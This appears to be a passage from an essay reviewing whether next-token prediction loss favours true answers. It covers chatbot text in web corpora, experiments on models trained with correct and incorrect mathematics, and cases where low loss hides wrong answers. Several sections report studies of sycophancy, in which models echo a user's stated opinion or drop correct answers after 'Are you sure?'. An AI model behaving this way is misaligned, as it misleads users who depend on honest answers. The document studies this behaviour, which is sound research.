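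WebText dates from 2019 and the other two filters from 2024, but recent corpora still use them or copy their method. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained on FineWeb-Edu and on FineMath, a mathematics corpus selected by a similar classifier. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) tested language models on 100 examples to choose one to label Romanian pages. The researchers labelled 50 of the examples by hand, and the other 50 were translations from FineWeb-Edu that kept the original classifier's scores. The ratings of a 2024 chat model therefore influenced the choice of a new rater for Romanian text.

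### AI-written text in the test set

The version of FineWeb-Edu included in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) contains pages collected as late as October 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT's release. By then chatbots were writing a growing share of the web, so even an unfiltered sample can contain text from models trained on human approval.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026, 24% of pages in Common Crawl contained text that AI had generated or edited. Common Crawl is the public archive from which FineWeb and many other corpora come. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages and corrects for detectors' false alarms and for the AI text they miss. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. It was 32.8% for English-only pages, but only about 6% on .edu and .gov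 sites.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran one of the same detectors on English pages from the same archive and found signs of AI writing on 10% of those collected in July 2026. That is about a third of Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English pages. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text and adjusted for detector errors, which may explain part of the difference.

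Estimates for new pages are closer together. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Bestvater and colleagues also found 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release. For articles alone, Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports the firm Graphite's finding that AI had written about as many as people had since November 2024. A developer who tests on new pages to avoid leakage will therefore get more chatbot text than one who samples the whole web.

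The amount matters for selection. Suppose that model X predicts chatbot prose better than model Y by 0.04 nats per token and predicts human prose worse by 0.01. If chatbots wrote 10% of the test tokens, Y has the lower average loss, by 0.9 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.005 nats. If they wrote 24%, X wins by 0.24 × 0.04 − 0.76 × 0.01 = 0.002 nats. The winner changes at 20%, which lies between the two published estimates. (Those estimates count pages, and the share of tokens may differ.)

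A model that predicts chatbot prose well has to predict its habits. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages scored 0.70 on a measure of positive sentiment, against 0.34 for other pages, and they link the difference to the sycophancy of current chatbots. They found no significant evidence that more AI text meant less factual accuracy, so AI text may affect a likelihood score mainly through tone and agreement. If chatbots agree with the user's stated opinion in 90% of the held-out transcripts, a model gets the best likelihood score by giving an agreeing reply a probability of 0.9.

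A model can learn to predict agreement from chatbots without predicting it from everyone, just as Andreas's small network learned to distinguish between authors. The model's answers then depend on how closely a user's prompt resembles a chatbot transcript. Unfortunately, people usually question language models in that format.

### Whether models without preference training echo the user

If likelihood alone can reward agreement, sycophancy should appear in base models, which have had only pretraining. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) reported that it does. In one test, a user introduces herself as a language researcher, says she disagrees with a claim about her field, and asks whether the model agrees with it. Larger models sided with the user more often, and reinforcement learning from human feedback made little difference. The researchers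 suggested that the models had learned from online discussions between people with similar views. Chatbot transcripts on the web are an unlikely explanation, since ChatGPT had not yet been released. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) likewise found that agreement grew with size in Google's PaLM models, and that training them to follow instructions raised it further.

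In 2023 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist repeated the test about language research on OpenAI's base models and got a different result. According to *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, the models agreed with the user only slightly more than half the time, and larger ones did not agree more. The base model davinci agreed 53.7% of the time, where 50% means no tendency either way. A commenter with access to the base version of GPT-4 reported 56.7%. Perez asked whether the two analyses had used different statistics, but recalculating the results with his statistic hardly changed them. A prompt closer to the original did not explain the discrepancy either. It raised davinci's rate to 56.7% and lowered that of a newer model, davinci-002, to 52.6%.

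Newer base models fall in between. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran the Perez questions on three openly documented families of models at each stage of training:

| Model family | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 93.5% |

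The figures are the share of answers that agree with the user. The tests differed, so the rise from about 54% to 72% in base models may not be due to chatbot text in newer corpora. Yang and colleagues also asked about politics and philosophy, and they used a language model to grade the answers and discarded unclear ones.

The middle column is more informative about likelihood. Supervised fine-tuning usually minimises the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on example conversations, and nobody rates the model's own answers at this stage. Agreement still rose in all three families before any preference training, although in SmolLM3 most of the rise came from an extra round of training before fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. They also note that much of the fine-tuning data was written by other companies' chatbots,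 which had been through preference training. Human approval could therefore still be the original cause, reaching the new models through the text.

Sycophancy can also mean giving up a correct answer, and the evidence on this is more favourable to base models. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. When the prompt included a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", every base model shifted towards B. Much of this shift was probably repetition, because the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which gives no opinion on the answer, had 50–100% of the effect of a professor's endorsement.

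Yao and colleagues also let each model answer and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers. Every model with further training changed its correct answers more often than its base model did, even when the two had the same initial confidence. The released models changed more than half of the answers in which they had been least confident. In the Tülu 3 family, these changes were most common after supervised fine-tuning and became less common after preference training. The tests used mainly models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and only one follow-up message, so the results may differ for longer arguments with larger models.

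### Removing approval from the test text, and what it costs

A developer can test on a random sample of the web taken before any quality filter. In the 1,000-page example, this restores the best probability of a yes to 0.5, the share of pages that say yes. The sample will also contain spam, product listings, cookie notices and recent chatbot text, and the ranking of models will partly depend on how well they predict these. Training on unfiltered text has a greater drawback, because it gives up the gains that FineWeb-Edu showed on tests of knowledge.

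Text from before ChatGPT's release avoids most chatbot writing. Common Crawl keeps dated snapshots, so a developer can draw test pages from one made before November 2022. Picking old pages out of a new snapshot is harder, since only 10% to 15% of the pages sampled for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* had a publication date in their code. The main drawback of old text is leakage, because any model trained on recent web corpora was probably trained on the old pages too. Developers can avoid this by training the candidates only on old text, but those models would then lack information about later events. Old text can also reflect human approval. For example, WebText's pages were selected using Reddit upvotes.

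Reweighting changes how much each page that passed the filter counts. If the developer knows the probability a(x) that the filter kept a page, multiplying the page's loss by 1/a(x) undoes the filter on average. The 300 "yes" pages each get a weight of 1/0.6 and together count as 500, and the 100 "no" pages each get a weight of 1/0.2 and together also count as 500. This fails when a(x) is zero. FineWeb-Edu drops every page that scores below its threshold, so reweighting can't recover the kinds of pages that always score below it. The developer has to get those from the original FineWeb.

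Weights can also reduce the influence of chatbot text, for example by counting .edu and .gov pages more heavily, but this changes the subject matter of the test. Weighting each page by the output of an AI-text detector is more direct, but it depends on the detector being right. Pew Research Center ran 62,370 pages through two detectors from the same company. They agreed on 96% of pages, but most pages show no sign of AI writing, so much of that agreement would occur by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.61. Weighting this way would also lose some human writing that resembles a chatbot's.

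## Transformers trained on correct and incorrect mathematics

People answer the same question differently, so a corpus contains contradictions even with votes, ratings and chatbot text removed. A model trained on it has to give each answer some probability. One hopeful argument is that training favours correct answers anyway, because they are easier to compress. A model that gives a text probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits, so a lower log loss means a shorter encoding. A few rules generate all the correct answers to a set of algebra problems, whereas careless mistakes follow no common rule and have to be stored one by one. A model trained to minimise log loss should therefore learn the correct rules and treat the mistakes as noise.

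Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, tested this argument on transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. He trained them from scratch on mathematics that contained known errors. In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, he reported a strong preference for correct solutions. In a later revision, he used a stricter measure, found a much smaller preference and withdrew three of the original claims.

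### Measuring a preference for correct solutions

In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appears twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x correctly simplifies to 2x + 15. In the random-error version, the program that writes the corpus introduces a mistake at one step, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In the coherent-error version, it applies one false rule to every problem of the same type. If the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, the answer becomes 2x + 5. Krestnikov trained separate models on the two versions, in four sizes from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters.

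He then gave each model a problem and computed its probability for the correct solution and for every wrong solution that the program could have written. The correct solution's share is

P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrong)]

where the sum runs over all those wrong solutions. Half the solutions to each problem are correct, so a model that copies frequencies gives half its probability to the correct solution and half to the wrong ones. Its share is exactly 50%, however it divides the wrong half among the possible errors.

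The usual pairwise test compares the correct solution with a single error, which is misleading when many errors are possible. Suppose there are ten, all equally likely. A model that copies the frequencies in its training data gives the correct solution 50% and each error 5%. Against any one error, the correct solution has 50/55, or 91%, of the combined probability, so it comes out as more likely in every comparison even though the model has no preference for correct mathematics.

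At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 59.0% against all the random errors and 77.6% against one sampled error. The correct solution was more probable than the sampled error on 87.4% of problems. The two pairwise figures therefore make the excess over 50% look three to four times larger than it is.

The table gives Krestnikov's results by size, including those from a second corpus in which the right and wrong solutions belong to different problems.

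| Parameters | Main corpus, random errors: share | Main corpus, random errors: pairwise wins | Second corpus, random errors: share | Second corpus, coherent errors: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 72% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

On the main corpus, no model below 86 million parameters prefers correct solutions, while on the second corpus the preference appears from 12 million. A model that has not mastered the arithmetic leaves some probability on mistakes, so the very low shares in the first column don't mean that small models prefer errors. In a related experiment, Krestnikov trained models on a corpus without any wrong solutions, where the share should be 100%, and found 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. Weak arithmetic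 could hide a small preference for correct solutions in the smaller models, but it cannot push a share above 50%.

The models gave the correct solution a higher probability than the one following the coherent false rule on 43.5% to 48.8% of problems on the main corpus. Part of the shortfall from 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get a higher probability. When the two solutions were equally long, the share was 46.7% to 49.3%. The models had no preference for the correct rule over a consistently applied false one.

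The log score does not reward the 59% share either. Right and wrong solutions are equally common in the corpus, so the model with the best expected score has a share of 50%. A model with an average share of 59% loses at least 0.024 bits more per problem on the choice between right and wrong, because the average of −log₂ 0.59 and −log₂ 0.41 is 1.024 bits instead of 1. The preference must therefore come from how these networks learn and generalise with limited training. Between two otherwise equal models, selection by held-out loss on similar text would slightly favour the one without this preference.

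### Errors that the model can predict

Krestnikov next varied how easily a model could predict which error would appear. He used models of a newer design, based on the Qwen3 family of language models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. He trained them on 500,000 texts, each equally likely to be correct or incorrect, and tested them on new problems. A typical multiplication problem had about 17 possible wrong answers.

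In the random condition, the program picked one of these at random. In the predictable condition, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error through a fixed table of ten amounts. If the table's entry for 3 were +7, for example, the answer to 23 × 14 would be given as 329 instead of 322, and answers to other problems whose chosen number ended in 3 would also be off by 7. A model can learn this pattern and use it to predict the incorrect answer to a problem it has never seen.

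| Wrong answers in training | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One coherent rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Predictable from one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 97.9% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

These figures are the correct answer's shares. A model that copies frequencies would score between 50% and 51.3%. At 474 million parameters, making the error predictable lowered the share from about 55% to about 43%. When the error depended on two or three digits, which the models learned less well, the share was about 49%. When it depended on all the numbers in the problem, in a way that no model learned, the share was 54.8%, almost the same as with random errors.

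The drop below 50% does not show that the models came to favour the false system. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the table would produce. Together, the two figures imply that roughly a third of the probability went to other wrong answers. The model may have moved towards the false system or become more uncertain about the correct answer, and Krestnikov says he cannot distinguish these explanations using his saved results. The random and predictable corpora also contained different problems, so the models trained on them may have differed in how well they learned to multiply.

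### The withdrawn claims and one exception

According to the first version, the preference for correct solutions grows as the false system takes longer to describe. Its main evidence came from corpora in which each wrong solution followed one of several false rules, picked at random. The correct solution won 46.6% of pairwise comparisons when there was one false rule and 88.3% when there were ten. But adding rules also adds possible wrong answers and leaves less probability for each. That alone raises the pairwise score. When Krestnikov measured the correct solution's share against all the possible wrong answers, it fell from 47.9% with one rule to 38.7% with ten.

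He then built false rules that stored 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. At 86 million parameters, the shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively, so the longer rules did no worse than the shorter ones. He also withdrew the claim that the preference exists at every model size and the claim that coherent errors push the correct solution below chance. The below-chance result was an effect of length. In the revision, he keeps compression only as an interpretation of the results, because the experiments did not measure it.

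The rule with one constant is an exception to the main finding. It is as coherent as a false rule can be, yet the correct answer's share was above 50% at all four model sizes, from 63.0% at 12 million parameters to 55.6% at 86 million. Models may therefore disfavour some coherent falsehoods. Krestnikov notes that this rule was built differently from the other coherent errors, but does not establish which of its properties caused the different result.

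### Majorities, top answers and Wikipedia

When one coherent false rule was more common than the correct one, the smallest models usually preferred the false solution. They did so in 72% of pairs when false solutions made up 60% of the corpus, and in 90% of pairs when false solutions made up 80%. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one possible wrong answer.

Random errors have less effect even when they are more common. At 86 million parameters, with four random errors for every correct solution in the training data, the correct solution's share was 36.1%. This is less than half, but well above the 20% that a model would score by copying the frequencies in that data.

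Users usually see only a model's top answer, and scattered errors are rarely the top answer. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% and each of ten wrong answers 6%, its top answer is right, even though the wrong answers total 60%. If one wrong answer had the whole 60%, it would be the top answer instead. Krestnikov found a difference of this kind when he had the models write out their most probable solutions. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of problems, and those trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%. The gap was at least 10 percentage points at every size, including sizes at which the share showed no preference.

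He also tested real text, replacing names, places, dates and other entities in Wikipedia paragraphs. In the coherent version, he used one fixed list of substitutions throughout the corpus, so a given city always became the same other city. On 2,000 new paragraphs, models preferred the original to this version only 45.9% to 48.7% of the time, so, as with the mathematics, they did not filter out a consistent falsehood.

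With random substitutions, the models preferred the original paragraph about 70% of the time. This isn't evidence that they preferred truth, because a model that copied frequencies would have preferred the original almost every time. A typical paragraph had eight substituted entities, each with a huge number of possible replacements, so any one false version was extremely improbable. Krestnikov draws no conclusion from the 70%. He could list all the possible errors only for some paragraphs with a single entity, which had about 2,800 possible replacements each. Even a model trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the correct entity only 5.6% of the combined probability, so this test didn't show whether the models preferred truth.

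### Why predicting text may build a representation of truth

Krestnikov measured the probabilities that models gave to solutions, not the models' internal states. Many researchers have found that a linear classifier can use a language model's internal state to separate true statements from false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that next-token loss could produce this separation because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that recognises one falsehood can then predict the next statement better.

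Their simplest experiment uses sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. If the first attribute is wrong, the model should stop expecting the correct attribute for the second subject. When there are very many possible attributes, knowing whether the sequence is true lowers the expected loss on the second attribute by H(ρ), the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ρ. This reduction is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are. Unlike in Krestnikov's experiments, the model gets a better log score here by tracking something related to truth.

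Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of which 99% were true. Within 1,000 batches it had memorised the correct attributes, and it predicted them with near certainty even after a false statement. A linear classifier could separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500 batches. Around the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute when the previous statement was false.

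Meta's Llama 3 8B behaved similarly. In statements about which language someone speaks, the correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the model's internal state in the direction that separates true from false statements generally made the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences.

Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in natural text is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled as certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels show whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that two meetings did not take place would contain two "false" events.

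In the simple experiment, "true" just means the attribute that most often follows a subject, and the false attributes are random. Suppose instead that the false attributes came from a second fixed list, which always gives Rome as the capital of France. Recognising which list a sequence uses would still save exactly H(ρ) bits, because the model could then predict the second attribute with certainty. If each list supplied half the sequences, nothing in the data would mark either one as true. The model would learn to distinguish the two lists, as Andreas's small network learned to distinguish authors.

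### Truthful personas and TruthfulQA

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) give a related explanation, based on who is writing, in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They suggest that truthful sources share features such as a formal style and certain beliefs, and that a model learns to treat these sources as a group, or persona. When a text seems to come from this group, the model can continue it truthfully even on topics it has not seen that source discuss.

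Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to elicit popular misconceptions, which they call imitative falsehoods when a model learns them from its training text. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest described what a mirror is. Lin and colleagues expected larger models to be less truthful because a model that fits human text better should also reproduce human misconceptions better. However, they had discarded many questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, which may have exaggerated the trend.

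The decline with size did not last. Lin and colleagues report better scores for several newer models, though still far below the human score. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2022 follow-up in which truthfulness fell with model size, then rose in the largest models. Some of the newer models were also trained on human feedback, so their improvement is not evidence about likelihood alone.

Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, a model tuned to follow instructions, on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on unrelated ones. The share of its answers that people judged truthful rose from 31.7% to 58.0%. Training on false answers lowered the share to 6.7%, and training on ordinary trivia did not raise it. This supports the idea that the model already grouped truthful answers together in some way. But "no" is often the correct answer on TruthfulQA, so part of the gain could come from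 learning to say no. On a separate set of misconceptions, the share rose only from 54.2% to 59.4%, which is within the margin of error.

The researchers also trained small transformers on invented arithmetic in which each operator has two meanings, such as addition and subtraction. They randomly called one meaning true and the other false. In one version of the data, some sources used the true meaning of nearly every operator and others used the false meaning. A model trained on this version correctly predicted how a truthful source would use an operator which that source had not used in the training data. In another version, each source was truthful about a different set of operators, and a model trained on it did not generalise reliably. For the most truthful source, it favoured the false meaning.

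The model learned from the sources' agreement. Both meanings were coherent, and swapping the words "true" and "false" would not have changed any of the equations. The model's internal state encoded both answers, and Joshi and colleagues suggest that it picks between them according to the source. They claim to have shown only that such groupings exist, and they caution that the features behind them may be superficial.

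### Rival positions on contested questions

On a contested question, each side's claims usually fit together. People who think *Tyrannosaurus* was warm-blooded and people who think it was not each give a consistent account of its growth, bones and behaviour, so a reader who knows a writer's side can usually predict the writer's next claim. The mistaken side's claims therefore resemble a coherent false rule much more than random errors. In nearly all of Krestnikov's coherent conditions, the models showed no preference for the correct side when the two sides were equally common, and the smallest models followed the majority when they were not. A truth encoding or a persona might likewise record which side a writer is on. Showing which side is right requires something besides the assertions, as it did with the equally scored world models that disagreed about the ten writers' answers.

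A coherent falsehood may still conflict with other facts. Krestnikov tested a version of this by adding steps that checked the results of a coherent false rule against another kind of calculation. The smallest models then preferred the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs, up from 47.2%. At 86 million parameters, the figure rose from 51.4% to 60.5%. He measured only pairwise wins, so the real preference may be smaller. Supporters of a false theory about *Tyrannosaurus* might likewise need a special excuse for each measurement that conflicts with it, which would make their text harder to predict. The truth has this advantage only if people write about the conflicting measurements and the excuses are hard to predict. If one stock excuse covers every case, the theory remains coherent.

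The models were small and trained on artificial contradictions. The largest had 3.08 billion parameters and was trained for less than half a pass through its texts, which were all formal mathematics. The network's design may also matter, since a 413-million-parameter model built like GPT-2 had a share of 51.2% against random errors, while a Qwen3 model of about the same size had 56.8%. Real falsehoods also fall between the two kinds of error in the experiments. For example, believers in a conspiracy theory may agree on its main claim but contradict each other about the details. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial language models and considers the findings untested in subjects with competing bodies of real-world knowledge.

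## Low loss with wrong answers where no human claims are involved: copying, parity, orbits and street maps

A model can predict strings of bits, routes through real streets or the positions of planets with very low loss and still get related things wrong, such as the law that produced them. Nobody disagrees about these data, and a simple program can check every answer, so the errors can't be explained by false claims in the training data. Krestnikov's models also often gave wrong answers, but that was to be expected because half of the solutions in their training text were wrong.

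### A copying error that the average hides

In a copying task, a model reads a string of bits and a stop symbol, then has to output the same string. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that if a transformer confidently copies a certain string, however far the string extends, it must fail to copy some other long strings. They also prove that its average loss on these can be almost as low as on the string it copies correctly.

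The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues. If two inputs have the same length and the same last symbol, and differ in a small enough fraction of their positions, a transformer gives nearly the same output probabilities for both. Flipping one bit of a very long string changes only a tiny fraction of its positions. A model that copies the original string correctly will therefore output that same string for the altered input, and the copy will be wrong at the flipped bit.

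Suppose the original string is 10,000 zeros and the model gives each zero a probability of 0.999. On the string with a single one, the model loses 0.001 nats at each zero and 6.9 nats at the one. The average is 0.0017 nats per bit, compared with 0.0010 for the string of zeros. With a million bits, the two averages would differ by only 0.000007 nats. As the strings get longer and the model's confidence approaches certainty, the average loss on the wrongly copied string approaches zero.

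The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the type used in most current language models, as long as their position encodings are bounded, as most common ones are. Veličković and colleagues also assume that the model always outputs the most probable bit and that its probabilities never fall below some small floor. They compute the loss with the model's own output as context, whereas held-out scoring uses the true text, but the two contexts differ in only one bit, so the averages should behave alike. The theorem shows that such strings exist but doesn't show that a test set would contain many of them.

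Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on a small transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits and on Gemma 3 4B, a general language model from Google. They compared how each model copied a string of zeros and the same string ending in a one. In both models, the output probabilities for the two strings converged as the strings grew longer, and so did the average losses. The probability of copying the zeros stayed high at most lengths, while the probability of copying the other string collapsed. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of the line or of its turn too early.

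Averaging causes this failure, as it does with the rare contested claims in web text. The loss at the flipped bit is large, so a developer who looked at that bit alone would see the error, but they would have to know where to look. Averaging also weakens the training signal. Veličković and colleagues show that the gradient from a wrongly copied string vanishes under the same conditions, so training on such strings would barely correct the model.

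### Accuracy and confidence in one number

The log score can favour the less accurate model even on single yes-or-no questions, where no averaging over a long string is involved. Suppose a model picks the right answer with accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. Its average loss is then

−a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

The table gives the loss for four such models.

| Accuracy | Confidence | Average loss in nats |
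|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.61 |
| 80% | 99% | 0.93 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.55 |

A developer who selects by perplexity would choose the first model over the second, although the first makes 50% more mistakes. At 99% confidence, a model must be about 87% accurate to match the first model's loss, and the required accuracy approaches 100% as confidence does. Too little confidence also raises a model's loss, which is why the fourth model has a higher loss than the third even though it is right more often.

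Defenders of the log score can reply that a proper score is meant to punish overconfidence. The second model assigns its answers a probability of 99%, which implies one error in 100, but it makes 20. Anyone who bet at those odds would lose heavily. Of the model's 0.93 nats of loss, 0.50 is the entropy of an event with a probability of 80%, and 0.43 is the penalty for overconfidence. A developer can often remove this penalty without retraining by using a separate set of held-out answers to rescale the model's probabilities. Changing 99% to 80% turns the second model into the third, which beats the first.

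The reply is convincing when people will use the probabilities, but less so when they will see only the top answer, because then accuracy matters rather than confidence. Rescaling also works only if the questions used for it resemble the ones the model will be given later.

Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to determine whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, a task known as parity. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps, then measured the loss and accuracy of each on new strings. On strings of the same lengths as those in training, lower loss went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with lower loss tended to be less accurate. The most accurate checkpoint on the long strings had one of the worst losses and was one of the most confident.

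The model's growing confidence matched its growing accuracy on short strings but not on long ones. The log score on the long strings still measured how good the probabilities were, but it was a poor guide to which checkpoint gave the most right answers. This was a single artificial task that transformers are known to find hard at new lengths, so it doesn't show how often such reversals occur in ordinary language modelling.

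### Routes through Manhattan

A model may also predict the next token almost perfectly without learning the structure behind the data. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until every column is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, yet its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions. If the players choose columns at random, its log loss is also close to the best possible.

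Their main experiment used taxi rides. They took the start and end points of real rides in Manhattan and generated turn-by-turn directions between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One dataset contained shortest paths, another contained shortest paths on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third contained random walks. They trained transformers of two sizes on each dataset and kept the one that did better on held-out data. For all three datasets, nearly 100% of the chosen model's top predictions were legal turns. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of start and end points.

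The researchers then tested whether these models behaved as if they had a coherent map. In the compression test, they took two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, and checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after both, as it should. In the detour test, they sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one and checked whether it still reached the destination by a valid route.

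| Training routes | Compression score (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% random detours | 10% random detours | 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's directions implied, adding a street wherever a route required one. Even the map from the random-walk model had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers over other streets. When they took correct routes and added random errors at the same rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the true street map.

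Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reached a different conclusion about the random-walk model by examining its internal state. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from this state with at least 90% accuracy. They could also recover the exact set of legal turns for 99.4% of intersections. When they edited the state to place the taxi on a different side of its destination, still next to it, the model usually chose the correct turn from the new position.

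Beckmann and colleagues argue that the model has an accurate map but sometimes fails to track its position on it. The representations of thousands of intersections overlap in a small part of the internal state, so if the signal for the correct intersection is weak, a wrong one can become more active. This happens mostly on trips unlike those in the training data. On the trips used to draw the strange map, the destination was typically 32 moves from the start, compared with 9 in training. When they artificially strengthened the signal for the correct intersection, the share of trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Tracking errors therefore explain a good part of the model's failures, though this correction did not remove all of them.

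In the other two models, Beckmann and colleagues could identify far fewer intersections with the same accuracy, only 12.7% in the model trained on shortest paths and 17.1% in the one trained on altered shortest paths. These models' internal states do contain some information about position, since a classifier that Vafa and colleagues trained on them located the taxi more than 90% of the time. All three models predicted legal turns almost perfectly on the kind of route they were trained on, but only one had a good map. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the training data mattered most. Random walks go everywhere, including down wrong turns that shortest paths rarely take.

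### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that predicts orbits has also learned the law of gravity. Kepler could describe the planets' paths accurately before Newton explained them with laws that also applied to other problems.

The researchers used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' next positions. On held-out systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (an R² above 0.9999). Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumes each planet stays where it is.

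They then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. In one test, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly. In another, they used thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for a formula that matched the predicted strength of the force. The correct formula is Newton's, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's formula all five times.

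Part of this failure may have been unavoidable. A light planet's path around its star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so its positions give almost no information about that mass, which the force formula needs. Two models could predict the positions equally well and disagree about the mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the model two true force values from each test system, which left only the effect of distance to work out. In the test on our solar system, they also rescaled the forces on each planet to have the same maximum, which removes the planet's mass from the problem. The force predictions were still poor, so missing information about mass cannot be the whole explanation.

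The model may instead have learned only as much as predicting positions requires. Similar experiments with the board game Othello support this. Vafa and colleagues trained a model to predict moves and then trained it further to reconstruct the board. It often reconstructed a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the true one. Training on moves still helped a transformer judge which colour had more pieces, with 96% accuracy compared with 75% without that training.

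Vafa and colleagues also gave a small force-prediction test to three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of their predictions were poor, although text about Newton's law is plentiful. The prompt gave ten force values for each solar system without identifying them as forces. Newer models may do better.

Building in the right assumptions can make the law of gravitation recoverable. Vafa and colleagues note that Lemos and colleagues recovered it in 2023 from orbital data, using a neural network designed to obey Newton's laws of motion. With those laws built in, the orbits were enough to determine the law of gravitation.

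### Good predictions and wrong parameters

The same gap between prediction and explanation appears in models with only two or three parameters. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, generated data scattered around the line y = x and fitted two models. The first could fit the correct line but assumed the wrong shape for the scatter. The second assumed the correct shape but had to place its line 0.45 too high at x = 0. On 395,000 test points, the second had the better average log-likelihood (−1.389 against −1.420), but its predictions of y had a larger typical error (1.025 against 1.000). Log-likelihood scores the whole predicted distribution, and here the second model gained more from the correct shape than it lost from the misplaced line.

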